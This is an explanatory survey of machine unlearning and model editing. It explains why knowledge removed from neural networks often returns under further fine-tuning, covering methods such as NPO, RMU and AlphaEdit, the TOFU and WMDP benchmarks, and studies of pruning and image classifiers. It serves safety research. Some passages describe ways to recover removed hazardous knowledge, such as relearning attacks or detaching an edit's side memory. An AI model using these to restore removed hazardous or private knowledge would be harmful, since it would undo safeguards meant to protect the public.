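# Keeping neural networks able to learn while stopping removed knowledge from returning

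## What plasticity, removal and relearning mean, and how they are measured

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to remove part of that knowledge, such as a private person's details or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Several methods try to do this without training a new network from scratch, and some appear to work when tested immediately afterwards. But the knowledge often returns when someone trains the network further, and this can happen even when the new training data are unrelated to it.

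In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on facts about invented authors, including one whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. They then removed the facts about him, and the model answered that his parents were a merchant and a teacher. After further training on 30% of the removed material, it again answered florist and game developer.

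Researchers call this return relearning. They call it harmful when the later training uses some of the removed content, and benign when it uses other data. A network that could not change would never relearn the removed content, but it could not learn new tasks either. This raises the questions of which techniques keep a network trainable without letting the removed content return, and whether a more trainable network relearns that content faster.

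### Fine-tuning, editing and unlearning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative log probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answer, averaged over the answer. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, going through them five times in batches of 32, for a total of 625 steps.

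Model editing changes particular weights or neurons. An editor first looks for the parameters that carry a piece of knowledge, for instance by checking which neurons respond strongly to it, and then alters or prunes (deletes) them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists editing and pruning among the current approaches to hazardous knowledge.

Unlearning usually works by fine-tuning a model to remove knowledge. It needs a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Unlearning overlaps with editing. KLUE, for example, fine-tunes a model to forget but updates only the neurons that seem to hold the targeted knowledge.

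Researchers define successful removal differently. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) say the unlearned model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. Barez and colleagues define forgetting more strictly, saying the system should neither show the knowledge nor retain it. The difference matters here because two models can give identical answers with very different weights, and later fine-tuning starts from the weights. A model could therefore meet the behavioural standard at release and fail it after twenty steps of training.

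### Three base unlearning methods

Defences against relearning usually build on an ordinary removal procedure, the base unlearning method. Three of these recur throughout the literature.

Gradient difference (GD) continues ordinary training on the retain set and reverses it on the forget set. It minimises the retain loss minus the forget loss, so each step tends to make the retained answers more likely and the removed answers less likely. Its weakness is that the forget loss can grow without limit, because a model can always give an answer a lower probability. Zhang and colleagues studied the reversed half alone, known as gradient ascent. They found that the gradient stays roughly the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the answer, so the weights keep moving until the output turns to gibberish. The retain term helps, but Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after two passes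 even with methods that used retain data.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a loss that cannot fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β), averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive setting. The loss is high while the model is still as likely to give the old answer as the original model was, and it levels off near zero as the answer becomes improbable.

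Differentiating this shows that each example's push on the weights equals its push under gradient ascent times 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). With β at 1, that multiplier starts at 1, then drops to about 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore nearly stop moving the weights. With β close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. On Maini and colleagues' dataset of invented authors, NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods already struggled to forget a tenth.

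Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next for each token. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pick one layer and a fixed random direction. The forget loss is the squared distance between that layer's activations on forget-set text and a scaled-up vector in the chosen direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the layer's activations on retain-set text and the original model's activations on the same text. Training minimises the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. On hazardous text, the later layers then receive something close to a large, uninformative constant vector. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, says that the forget-set representations collapse to a single point.

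There is some doubt about how much knowledge RMU removes. It changes only three layers, and Li, Pan and colleagues wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". But they also found evidence of removal. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers off the activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, although it needed fewer than 50 on the original model. Neither test changes the model's weights, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of later training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that later training could restore the knowledge, because RMU changes the activations largely along their principal directions, those in which they vary most, and changes along these directions are easy to reverse.

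### The test sets

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations. A model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the rest. Further questions about real authors and world facts measure how much unlearning damages other knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used GD to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, scores fell sharply on the invented authors it should have remembered, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

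Because the facts are invented, they can enter the model only through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same starting model on the retain set alone therefore produces, with little compute, a comparison model that never learned them. Maini and colleagues compared unlearned models with such a model. For each forget-set question, they measured the probability each model gave to several wrong answers relative to a reworded right one. They then used a statistical test to compare the distributions of these ratios in the two models. None of their four baseline methods reached a p-value above 0.05, the level at which the test no longer detected a difference, even when the model had to forget only two authors.

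*FaithUn* (2025) tests for what it calls superficial unlearning, where connected facts survive when they should be removed, or unrelated facts are lost because they look relevant. It uses facts about real people, which models learn in pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text and other large collections. The material is more realistic than TOFU's, but a true never-learned control would need a pretraining run that leaves those people out, which takes far more compute than a short fine-tuning run.

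WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has the same drawback. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* and 4,157 in the first release. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge by covering its precursors, neighbours and components, so that the test does not reveal anything dangerous. Random guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, its scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped a great deal, so RMU removed more knowledge than intended.

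Li, Pan and colleagues collected retain texts close in subject to the forget texts, on general biology for example, but found that RMU worked better with unrelated encyclopaedia articles. Their explanation was that closely related text could teach the model the removed knowledge again. If that is right, relearning can begin during removal.

### Three uses of the word plasticity

Li, Tao and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean the ability to learn new tasks, which networks can lose over long training. They measure it by fine-tuning a copy of the released model on each of four tasks (sorting news stories by topic, judging sentiment, matching paraphrases and solving school mathematics problems) and recording the test accuracy. Counting the training steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy would also work. More plasticity is better by either measure.

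In work on pruned networks, "neuroplasticity" means the recovery of a lost function after someone deletes the neurons that carried it and resumes training. A safety engineer may not want this recovery. High neuroplasticity may come from high plasticity in the first sense, but it may also come from surviving neurons that already held part of the function. In that case, it is weak evidence of how well the network would learn an unfamiliar task.

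"Plasticity" can also mean the ability to keep forgetting. A provider that receives repeated deletion requests needs a model that forgets as well on the twentieth request as on the first. Learning and forgetting both require weights that can still change, so the two abilities probably overlap somewhat, but a model could in principle be good at one and poor at the other. It is safest to use "plasticity" only for learning new tasks and "neuroplasticity" for recovery after pruning, and to describe the ability to keep forgetting without a shorthand term.

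### Why slow return is ambiguous

If a model regains removed content after a few steps of training, it may be a fast learner that would have picked up any content of similar difficulty as quickly. Or the removal may have left structure, features or weights that make this content easier to regain than it would be for a model that never had it to learn. This could happen with RMU, which alters three layers and leaves whatever the rest of the network stored before.

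These two causes lead to different predictions. If general plasticity is responsible, anything that slows the learning of new tasks should slow the return by a similar factor, and a model that never learned the content should acquire it just as fast. If residual structure is responsible, the removed content should return faster than a model that never learned it can acquire it. Items missing from the new training data might also return, which general plasticity cannot explain unless they can be inferred from that data. Both causes can operate at once, and the practical question is then how much each contributes.

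Suppose a developer adds a defence, fine-tunes the model on some of the forget set, and finds that little of the removed knowledge returns. Li, Tao and colleagues point out that the developer cannot tell from this result alone whether the model has selective resistance, where only the removed content is slow to return, or a general loss of plasticity. A model that responds weakly to every update would score just as well.

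Three invented models make the point in numbers:

| Model (invented) | Steps to learn a new task | Steps to regain the removed content | Regaining divided by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

Only C resists relearning selectively. It learns the new task as fast as A but takes five times as long to regain what was removed. B matches C in the regaining column, but it is also five times as slow as A at the new task. Its ratio is therefore the same as A's, and the removed content keeps whatever advantage it had in A. An attacker can get the same result by training B five times as long, and every honest user faces the same fivefold slowdown.

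A ratio of 1.0 has no special meaning by itself, because a hundred steps of sorting news stories and a hundred steps of memorising biographies are different amounts of learning. It makes sense to compare ratios between models trained on the same two tasks with the same settings. Measuring how much of the removed content remains requires comparison with a model that never learned it.

### The savings measure

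In memory experiments published in 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned them again. Even when he could no longer recite a list, relearning it took less time than learning it had, and he used the share of time saved to measure how much of the memory remained. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut found a similar effect in 1987 in a neural network whose connections each had a slow-changing weight and a fast-changing one. They trained the network on a set of associations, blurred these by training it on others, and then retrained it on only a few of the originals. The rest of the originals improved too. According to Barez and colleagues, early work on unlearning in image models applied the same idea by measuring how long it took, or how hard it was, to relearn the removed task.

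For an unlearned network the measure becomes:

savings = 1 − (steps for the unlearned model ÷ steps for the never-learned control)

Zero means that the unlearned model has no head start over a fresh model. A value near 1 means that nearly all the removed content is still easy to recover. The value is negative when the content returns more slowly than a fresh model would learn it, which some defences aim for.

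Suppose, in the same invented example, that an ordinary control that never learned the content needs 100 steps to learn it. Model A then has savings of 0.8 and model C has savings of zero. Model B also needs 100 steps, so its savings come out at zero too, which is wrong because B relearns the removed content five times as fast as it learns the new task. The error arises because the control learns at normal speed and B does not. A control given the same treatment that slowed B might need 500 steps, which would put B's savings at 0.8, the same as A's. The control therefore has to match the unlearned model in everything, including any defence applied afterwards, except its history with the removed content. Where no such control exists, the next best check is a test on unrelated new tasks.

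Published relearning scores often differ from this measure. Li, Tao and colleagues, for instance, retrain on 10% or 30% of the available forget set, or on 1,000 general instructions for the benign case, and report the highest score on the removed content across several learning rates and training lengths. This is a sensible worst case for a defender, but it measures how much is regained within set limits on data and training rather than how many steps relearning takes. Without a control, it also does not distinguish knowledge that returns from knowledge learned for the first time.

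The score that counts as no knowledge also needs to be chosen carefully. TOFU measures how much the wording of a model's answer overlaps with the true answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had seen any of the fictional authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning, presumably because the true answers repeat much of the questions' wording. Li, Tao and colleagues stop their unlearning at about 0.20, the average overlap between questions and randomly mismatched answers, so a later rise could partly reflect phrasing. Harmful retraining can also reveal some answers. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Astana, and another question about the same man contains his name. A model that trains on the second may do better on the first even if it kept no knowledge of him. Training a never-learned control on the same pairs would show the size of this effect.

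## Pruned neurons and edited facts after further training

Knowledge removed by deleting neurons can return when training resumes, even though the weights that carried it are gone. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found that it came back within a few passes through the data. They argued that this neuroplasticity makes it hard to remove knowledge permanently by model editing.

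### Deleting the neurons that respond to place names

Lo and colleagues used the language models DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each for three epochs (passes through the training data) on named entity recognition, the task of marking which words in a sentence name a person, place, organisation or something else. Then they tried to remove the concept of location names.

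To choose the neurons, they ran the model on sentences whose words were already labeled by concept. They ranked the neurons by the absolute difference between their average activation on location words and their average activation on all other words, so a neuron could rank high by being either more or less active on location words. They then set the weights of the top-ranked half to zero and retrained the model on the original task for eight epochs.

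The researchers tracked two quantities during retraining. Saliency is a neuron's place in the ranking, rescaled so that the top hundred neurons score 1. Similarity compares the five words that activated a neuron most before pruning with the five that activate it most afterwards. To calculate it, the researchers turned each set into word vectors (lists of numbers that place related words close together), averaged each set and took the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A value near 1 means the neuron responds to much the same kind of word as before.

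The table shows the average F1 score over three runs. F1 combines the share of names marked by the model that are correct with the share of true names that it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons deleted | Before | Pruned | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top-ranked half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top-ranked half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.507 |
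| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance and regained nearly all of it in two epochs. DistilGPT2 lost little and ended above its starting level, probably because it had by then trained for eleven epochs instead of three. Random pruning did more damage to DistilGPT2, which took about six epochs to return to its starting level.

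In DistilGPT2, deleting concept neurons hurt the model much less than deleting neurons at random, though it should have hurt more if the ranking had found the neurons that the task depends on. The model with targeted pruning recovered sooner mainly because it had less to recover. In absolute terms, the randomly pruned model gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). Lo and colleagues instead take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to deleting concept neurons.

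The DistilBERT collapse is a different problem, because deleting half the network seems to have broken the whole task, whichever concept guided the choice of neurons. The F1 score covers all kinds of names, so a fall to 0.034 means the model could no longer recognise people or organisations either. When Lo and colleagues targeted person names instead, the score fell to 0.037. They don't report pruning DistilBERT's neurons at random, which would show whether the choice mattered.

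### Did the concept move to earlier layers?

Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the high-saliency neurons, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, 20%. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

Some of this shift comes from the measurement method. Saliency is a rank, so some surviving neurons will always be at the top, however weakly they respond to place names. Pruning had removed the strongest responders, which were concentrated in the late layers, so the top-ranked survivors would tend to be in earlier layers even if the model had relearned nothing.

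The figures for DistilGPT2 are also inconsistent. The same unpruned model has 26% of its high-saliency neurons in the last layer in the targeted pruning results, but 7% in the random pruning results. If someone swapped the before and after columns in one table, random pruning may have moved the concept to earlier layers too. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%.

The second claim is that the concept moved to neurons "primed" for it because they had held something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Maltese", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was back among them. In scatter plots for DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency also tended to have high similarity. But in the run on person names, average similarity fell steadily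 from 0.93 in the lowest layer to 0.04 in the last, which had the highest saliency. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

### Recovery without a control

The retraining used the task's own training set, which labels more than 7,000 place names. This is harmful relearning, and even a network with no trace of the concept would have learned it from these labels. Two epochs is not obviously fast either, since the original fine-tuning took only three.

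A simple control would have been a pretrained DistilBERT with the same neurons deleted but no earlier fine-tuning on the task. If it had also reached 0.915 in two epochs, the earlier fine-tuning would have given the pruned model no advantage. But the control's pretraining data would still have included text about places, so it could only show what the pruned model retained of the task, not of the concept. Researchers have used controls that never learned the removed knowledge in experiments with image models.

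All three models were also small. Lo and colleagues give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but that version has 48 layers and their layer-by-layer results cover only 12. They probably used the smallest version, which has about 124 million parameters. The study shows that a damaged network recovers a function when retrained on that function. Either general plasticity or residual structure in the surviving half of the neurons would explain this.

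### Circuits that re-form after corruption

What comes back is easier to see when the damage leaves every component in place. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) studied a GPT-2 small circuit, a group of components that together perform one task. The task is to finish a sentence in which Mark and Rebecca go to the garden and Mark gives flowers to someone. Attention heads, which move information between words, perform most of the computation. Some heads suppress the repeated name, Mark, and others, called name mover heads, copy the remaining name, Rebecca, to the output.

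Chhabra and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between the scores it gives the two names. This difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after they fine-tuned the model for five epochs on sentences with the wrong ending, in which Mark gives flowers to Mark. The name mover heads still worked, but they now promoted the wrong name. When they trained the corrupted model on correct sentences, it regained its performance, and the same heads returned to their old roles more strongly than before. A second circuit, for comparing numbers, behaved the same way. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity too, although they deleted nothing.

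This is better evidence of residual structure than the pruning results. Heads within a layer are interchangeable before training begins, so a network trained from scratch would be no more likely to give a role to the same head than to any other in that layer. Here the role returned to the same head, which suggests that the corrupted weights still encoded the old arrangement.

The corruption was sometimes incomplete, however. When Chhabra and colleagues instead ended the sentences with random names, the model still ranked the right name slightly ahead of the others after three epochs. They also did not compare the recovery time with that of a model that lacked the circuit, so it is unknown how much the circuit sped up recovery.

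### How an edit changes the weights

The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite facts instead of deleting neurons. They treat part of the network as a lookup table. A transformer's feed-forward layers process each token separately, and each ends by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix *W*. For a prompt about who developed Windows Mobile, the incoming vector *k* (the key) encodes the subject and the relation, and the outgoing vector *v* = *Wk* (the value) makes "Microsoft" a likely answer. To change the answer to "Apple", the method finds a new value that produces "Apple" and then changes *W* so that it maps *k* to that value.

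ROME does this for one fact in one layer, and MEMIT does it for many facts at once, spread over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out the calculation. Let the columns of *K₁* be the keys of the facts to change and those of *V₁* their new values. Let *K₀* and *V₀* hold the keys and values of knowledge to keep, which editors usually estimate from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The change Δ should minimise

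‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones. The solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

*R* is the gap between the new values and what the layer currently produces. For a single fact with key *k*, let *s* = *k*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹*k*. The edit closes a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of the gap. The more the stored facts use the direction of *k*, the smaller *s* is and the further the edit falls short, because a full change would damage those facts. If they hardly use that direction, *s* is large, and at *s* = 9 the edit closes 90% of the gap. ROME makes a change of the same form but scales it to close the whole gap.

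Because this is a compromise, the damage builds up over many edits. AlphaEdit avoids it by restricting the change to the null space of *K₀*, the directions that the stored keys do not use. Fang and colleagues decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01, since few are exactly zero. If these form the columns of *Û*, the projection matrix is P = ÛÛᵀ, and PK₀ is close to zero. Therefore

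(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

and the stored keys still lead to their old values. For a first batch of edits, the change added to *W* is R K₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. Later batches need an extra term to protect the earlier edits.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, a dataset for replacing true facts with false ones. The model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases after editing with AlphaEdit and 65.7% after editing with MEMIT.

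The projection protects stored knowledge from the edit but does not constrain later training. If fine-tuning adds a change *G*, the output for the stored keys becomes V₀ + GK₀, and the output for an edited key shifts by *Gk*. The equation does not limit GK₀ or *Gk*. The projection also does not preserve the network's ability to learn, although Fang and colleagues show that it helps the network retain what it has already learned.

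### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated questions, mostly about common sense. They either updated all the weights or used low-rank methods such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits to answers in zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

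| Model and editing method | After editing | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that edits generally decay with fine-tuning and that full fine-tuning weakens them most. It reduces their success rate by 38% on average, compared with about 29% for LoRA. The loss varies widely, from about 5% for GPT-J to 74% for Llama2. With LoRA, an edit can disappear from the model's answers but remain in its weights, because LoRA leaves the edited matrix unchanged. Removing the matrices that LoRA adds restores the edited model.

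Fine-tuning can also bring out content that was not visible before. One edit was meant to change an actress's mother tongue from French to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated data, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits had been suppressing this one and that fine-tuning removed those other edits. This resembles benign relearning, except that what surfaced was an edit rather than removed knowledge.

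AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because AlphaEdit places its edits in a null space that stored knowledge does not use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising the loss. The algebra makes this doubtful. A training step on a token with key *h* changes *W* by a multiple of *gh*ᵀ, where *g* is the gradient at the layer's output. The step's effect on *Pk*, the part of an edited key *k* that lies in the null space, is proportional to *h*ᵀ*Pk*, which is close to zero whenever *h* resembles the stored keys, as it should for ordinary text.

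A more likely cause is that fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, which alters the key that reaches the edited layer. AlphaEdit's change responds only to *Pk*, which may be a small part of the key. A slight drift in *Pk* could therefore disable the edit. Cheng and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

### What replaces a lost edit

When an edit fades, the original answer does not necessarily return. On CounterFact, an edit is successful when the new answer is more likely than the original. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, unedited Llama2 met this condition for 20% of the facts. The figure rose to 99% after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, then fell to 49% after full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had simply undone the edits, the figure should have returned to about 20%. A model that had lost both answers would be expected to score near 50%.

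GPT2-XL fell from 100% to 22% under the same treatment. This is close to the 16% Fang and colleagues measured on unedited GPT-J, so the original answers probably regained most of their lead over the edited ones. Individual cases varied. One edit had changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Another had moved an Indian television programme to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model gave the original answer again.

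Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied this more closely in GPT2-XL. They edited 50 facts that the model had learned, removed related text from the fine-tuning data and tracked the probability of each answer. When asked who developed Windows Mobile 6.5, the original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of 26%. Editing with ROME raised "Apple" to 99%. After two epochs of fine-tuning, "Intel" led with 25%, and "Microsoft" was not among the top three. Across the edited facts, a related word usually became the most likely answer after fine-tuning, and the original answer stayed unlikely.

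They take this to mean that ROME erases the old knowledge well, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Their fine-tuning data avoided the subject, so training did little to push the model back toward the original answer. Testing whether a model relearns an edited-out answer faster than it learns a new one would require training the edited model on "Microsoft" and on a similar fact it had never known, then comparing the number of steps each took. Neither Wen and Zhang nor Cheng and colleagues did this. Their results show only how long the replacement lasts.

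### Protecting an edit by training fewer layers

Wen and Zhang found that edits faded faster than knowledge from pretraining. Editing reduced the recall of unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning left it there. When they edited an early layer, then fine-tuned only the last eight of 48 layers and froze the rest, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones. But the edits lasted longer partly because the model had lost plasticity. Fine-tuning took more epochs to reach the same result, and Wen and Zhang list the reduced ability to acquire new knowledge as a limitation.

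Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama2, where fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning all layers. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, edit success was 72% when they trained the unedited layers, 66% when they trained the edited layers and 98% when they trained all layers. The two studies may be compatible. Wen and Zhang trained layers after the edit, which cannot change its key, whereas the unedited layers in Llama2 may include earlier ones that can.

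The 98% figure may also be wrong. Both it and the corresponding figure for 1,000 edits match figures that Cheng and colleagues give elsewhere for GPT2-XL. In their main results for Llama2, success after training all layers is between 48% and 66%. If those numbers are right, training every layer removes at least as many edits as training only the edited layers.

Edits may make later learning harder too. Cheng and colleagues report that editing lowered the score on the fine-tuning task by 15% on average with full fine-tuning and by 6 to 7% with the low-rank methods. The drop was 37% for Llama2 with full fine-tuning and zero for GPT2-XL. They also describe the edited models' final performance as comparable to that of unedited ones, so it is unclear how serious the effect is.

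### Replacing an answer with a refusal

The same tools can be used for unlearning if the new answer contains no information. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited models to answer questions about the forget set with replies such as "I don't know". They compared this with standard unlearning methods, including GD, by measuring how much of the correct answer's wording remained in the models' replies.

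On 40 questions about real-world facts, AlphaEdit reduced this score to 0.08 in Llama2-7B and kept 0.69 on the retain set, while GD reduced it to 0.30 and kept 0.62. For facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning, AlphaEdit still removed more (0.05 against 0.25) but kept only 0.25 on the retain set, where GD kept 0.80. ROME damaged the model so badly in both tests that it scored near zero on everything. Li, Wang and colleagues could make ROME and MEMIT usable by joining several questions into one and giving them a single refusal, which reduces the number of edits.

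These scores come from models tested straight after editing. AlphaEdit's success rate in Llama2 fell by nearly half when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the edited model with LoRA. If refusals fade as quickly as false facts, the model will soon answer the questions again, and it might give the correct answer or only a related one. The results for false facts do not show which, because those edits push the model towards a specific wrong answer, unlike edits that make it refuse.

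Li, Wang and colleagues also recommend WISE, which stores its edits in a separate side memory. It preserved 0.28 of the wording on the real-world facts and 0.76 on the retain set, the second-best balance behind AlphaEdit. However, if the side memory leaves the original weights intact, they still contain the removed knowledge, and anyone who can download the model could disconnect the side memory and recover the answers without any training.

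## Forgotten images that return without being shown again

The pruning and editing studies had no control network that had never learned the removed content. For a small image classifier, such a control takes only a few hours to train. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained one and compared it with networks that had learned certain images and then unlearned them. After unlearning, accuracy on those images was about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of those images, raised it to nearly 100%. The control stayed at about 50%.

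### Testing memory with unusual airplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues mainly used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the network on all 50,000 training images and then made it unlearn 500 airplanes, a tenth of that class. Afterwards they fine-tuned it for ten epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and tested it on forgotten images left out of this fine-tuning.

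A network that has seen 4,500 airplanes can recognise most others. The control therefore scored almost perfectly on typical or randomly chosen airplanes, so a high score on those is not evidence that a network memorised them. Siddiqui and colleagues used published typicality scores to choose the most atypical airplanes. The control got slightly more than half of these wrong, so a network that gets nearly all of them right has probably memorised them.

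Three unlearning methods did especially badly. SCRUB pushes the network's answers on the forget set away from the original answers, Circuit Breakers does the same to its internal activations, and random relabelling trains it on random labels. All three lowered accuracy to near the control's level, but fine-tuning on the retain set restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

A second experiment used 500 atypical images from all ten classes, and its results make it unlikely that the fine-tuned networks had scored higher only because they answered "airplane" more often. The control's accuracy was very low and stayed there, while many of the unlearned networks again came close to 100%.

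### What the control rules out

General plasticity cannot explain the recovery. The retain set leaves out the forgotten images, and a network cannot work out their labels from it, however fast it learns. The control started from the same initial weights as the original network and trained on the retain set for 300 epochs, but still got half of the forgotten images wrong. The unlearned networks must therefore have kept something specific to those images, which is much stronger evidence of residual structure than the recovery of pruned language models.

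Siddiqui and colleagues report test accuracy on the same ten classes but never trained the networks on a new task, so they did not measure plasticity. The comparison is slightly uneven because the control had already fitted the retain set, so further training on it had less to change than in the networks that unlearning had disturbed. Running SCRUB on the control as well, then fine-tuning it on the retain set, would be a closer match. The control's accuracy on the forget set would probably return to about 50%, since it has no information about those images to recover.

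SCRUB's forgotten images returned less strongly when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the network on test images it had never seen instead of the retain set. This suggests that retraining on old examples moves the network back towards its original solution, which also fit the forgotten images.

Membership inference, a common privacy test, missed the problem. It predicts whether an image was in a network's training data, here from the network's loss on that image. Its predictions were right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the control, compared with 50% for guessing.

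The effect is smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set rose from 85.7% to 93.4% with retain-only fine-tuning, while the control's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had not forgotten much before the fine-tuning. All these results come from single runs, but the gaps on CIFAR-10 are probably too large to be due to chance.

### Distance from the original weights

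Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearned networks relearn easily when their weights have stayed close to the original weights. One of their two measures of closeness was the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of weights. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better.

The second was linear mode connectivity. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ₁ the unlearned set, the weights along a straight line between them are

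θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, with t running from 0 to 1

If accuracy stays high along the line, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, and training can easily move one back towards the other. If accuracy collapses in the middle, a barrier separates them. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original network and the control but none between the original and SCRUB's network.

Distance predicted resistance better than barriers did, but distance alone cannot be the cause. Reordering the units in each layer of SCRUB's network, and rearranging the connections to match, can move its weights far from the original ones without changing its answers or how fast it relearns. Distance is probably a useful sign only when it comes from training or noise that also disrupts what the network had stored.

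### Three ways to move the weights, and their cost

Siddiqui and colleagues turned this idea into three unlearning methods:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.
- **Weight Dist Reg** minimises the retain loss while maximising the distance from the original weights.
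- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** minimises the retain loss while raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, in order to create a barrier.

The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. Neither trains on the forget set. They disrupt the whole network and rebuild only what the retain set supports, a little like partial retraining. Some language-model methods combine such noise with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

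The table compares Weight Distortion with ordinary training on the retain set plus weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. "Later" means after fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

| Method and epochs of unlearning | Forget set, at first | Forget set, later | Test set, at first | Test set, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay, 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
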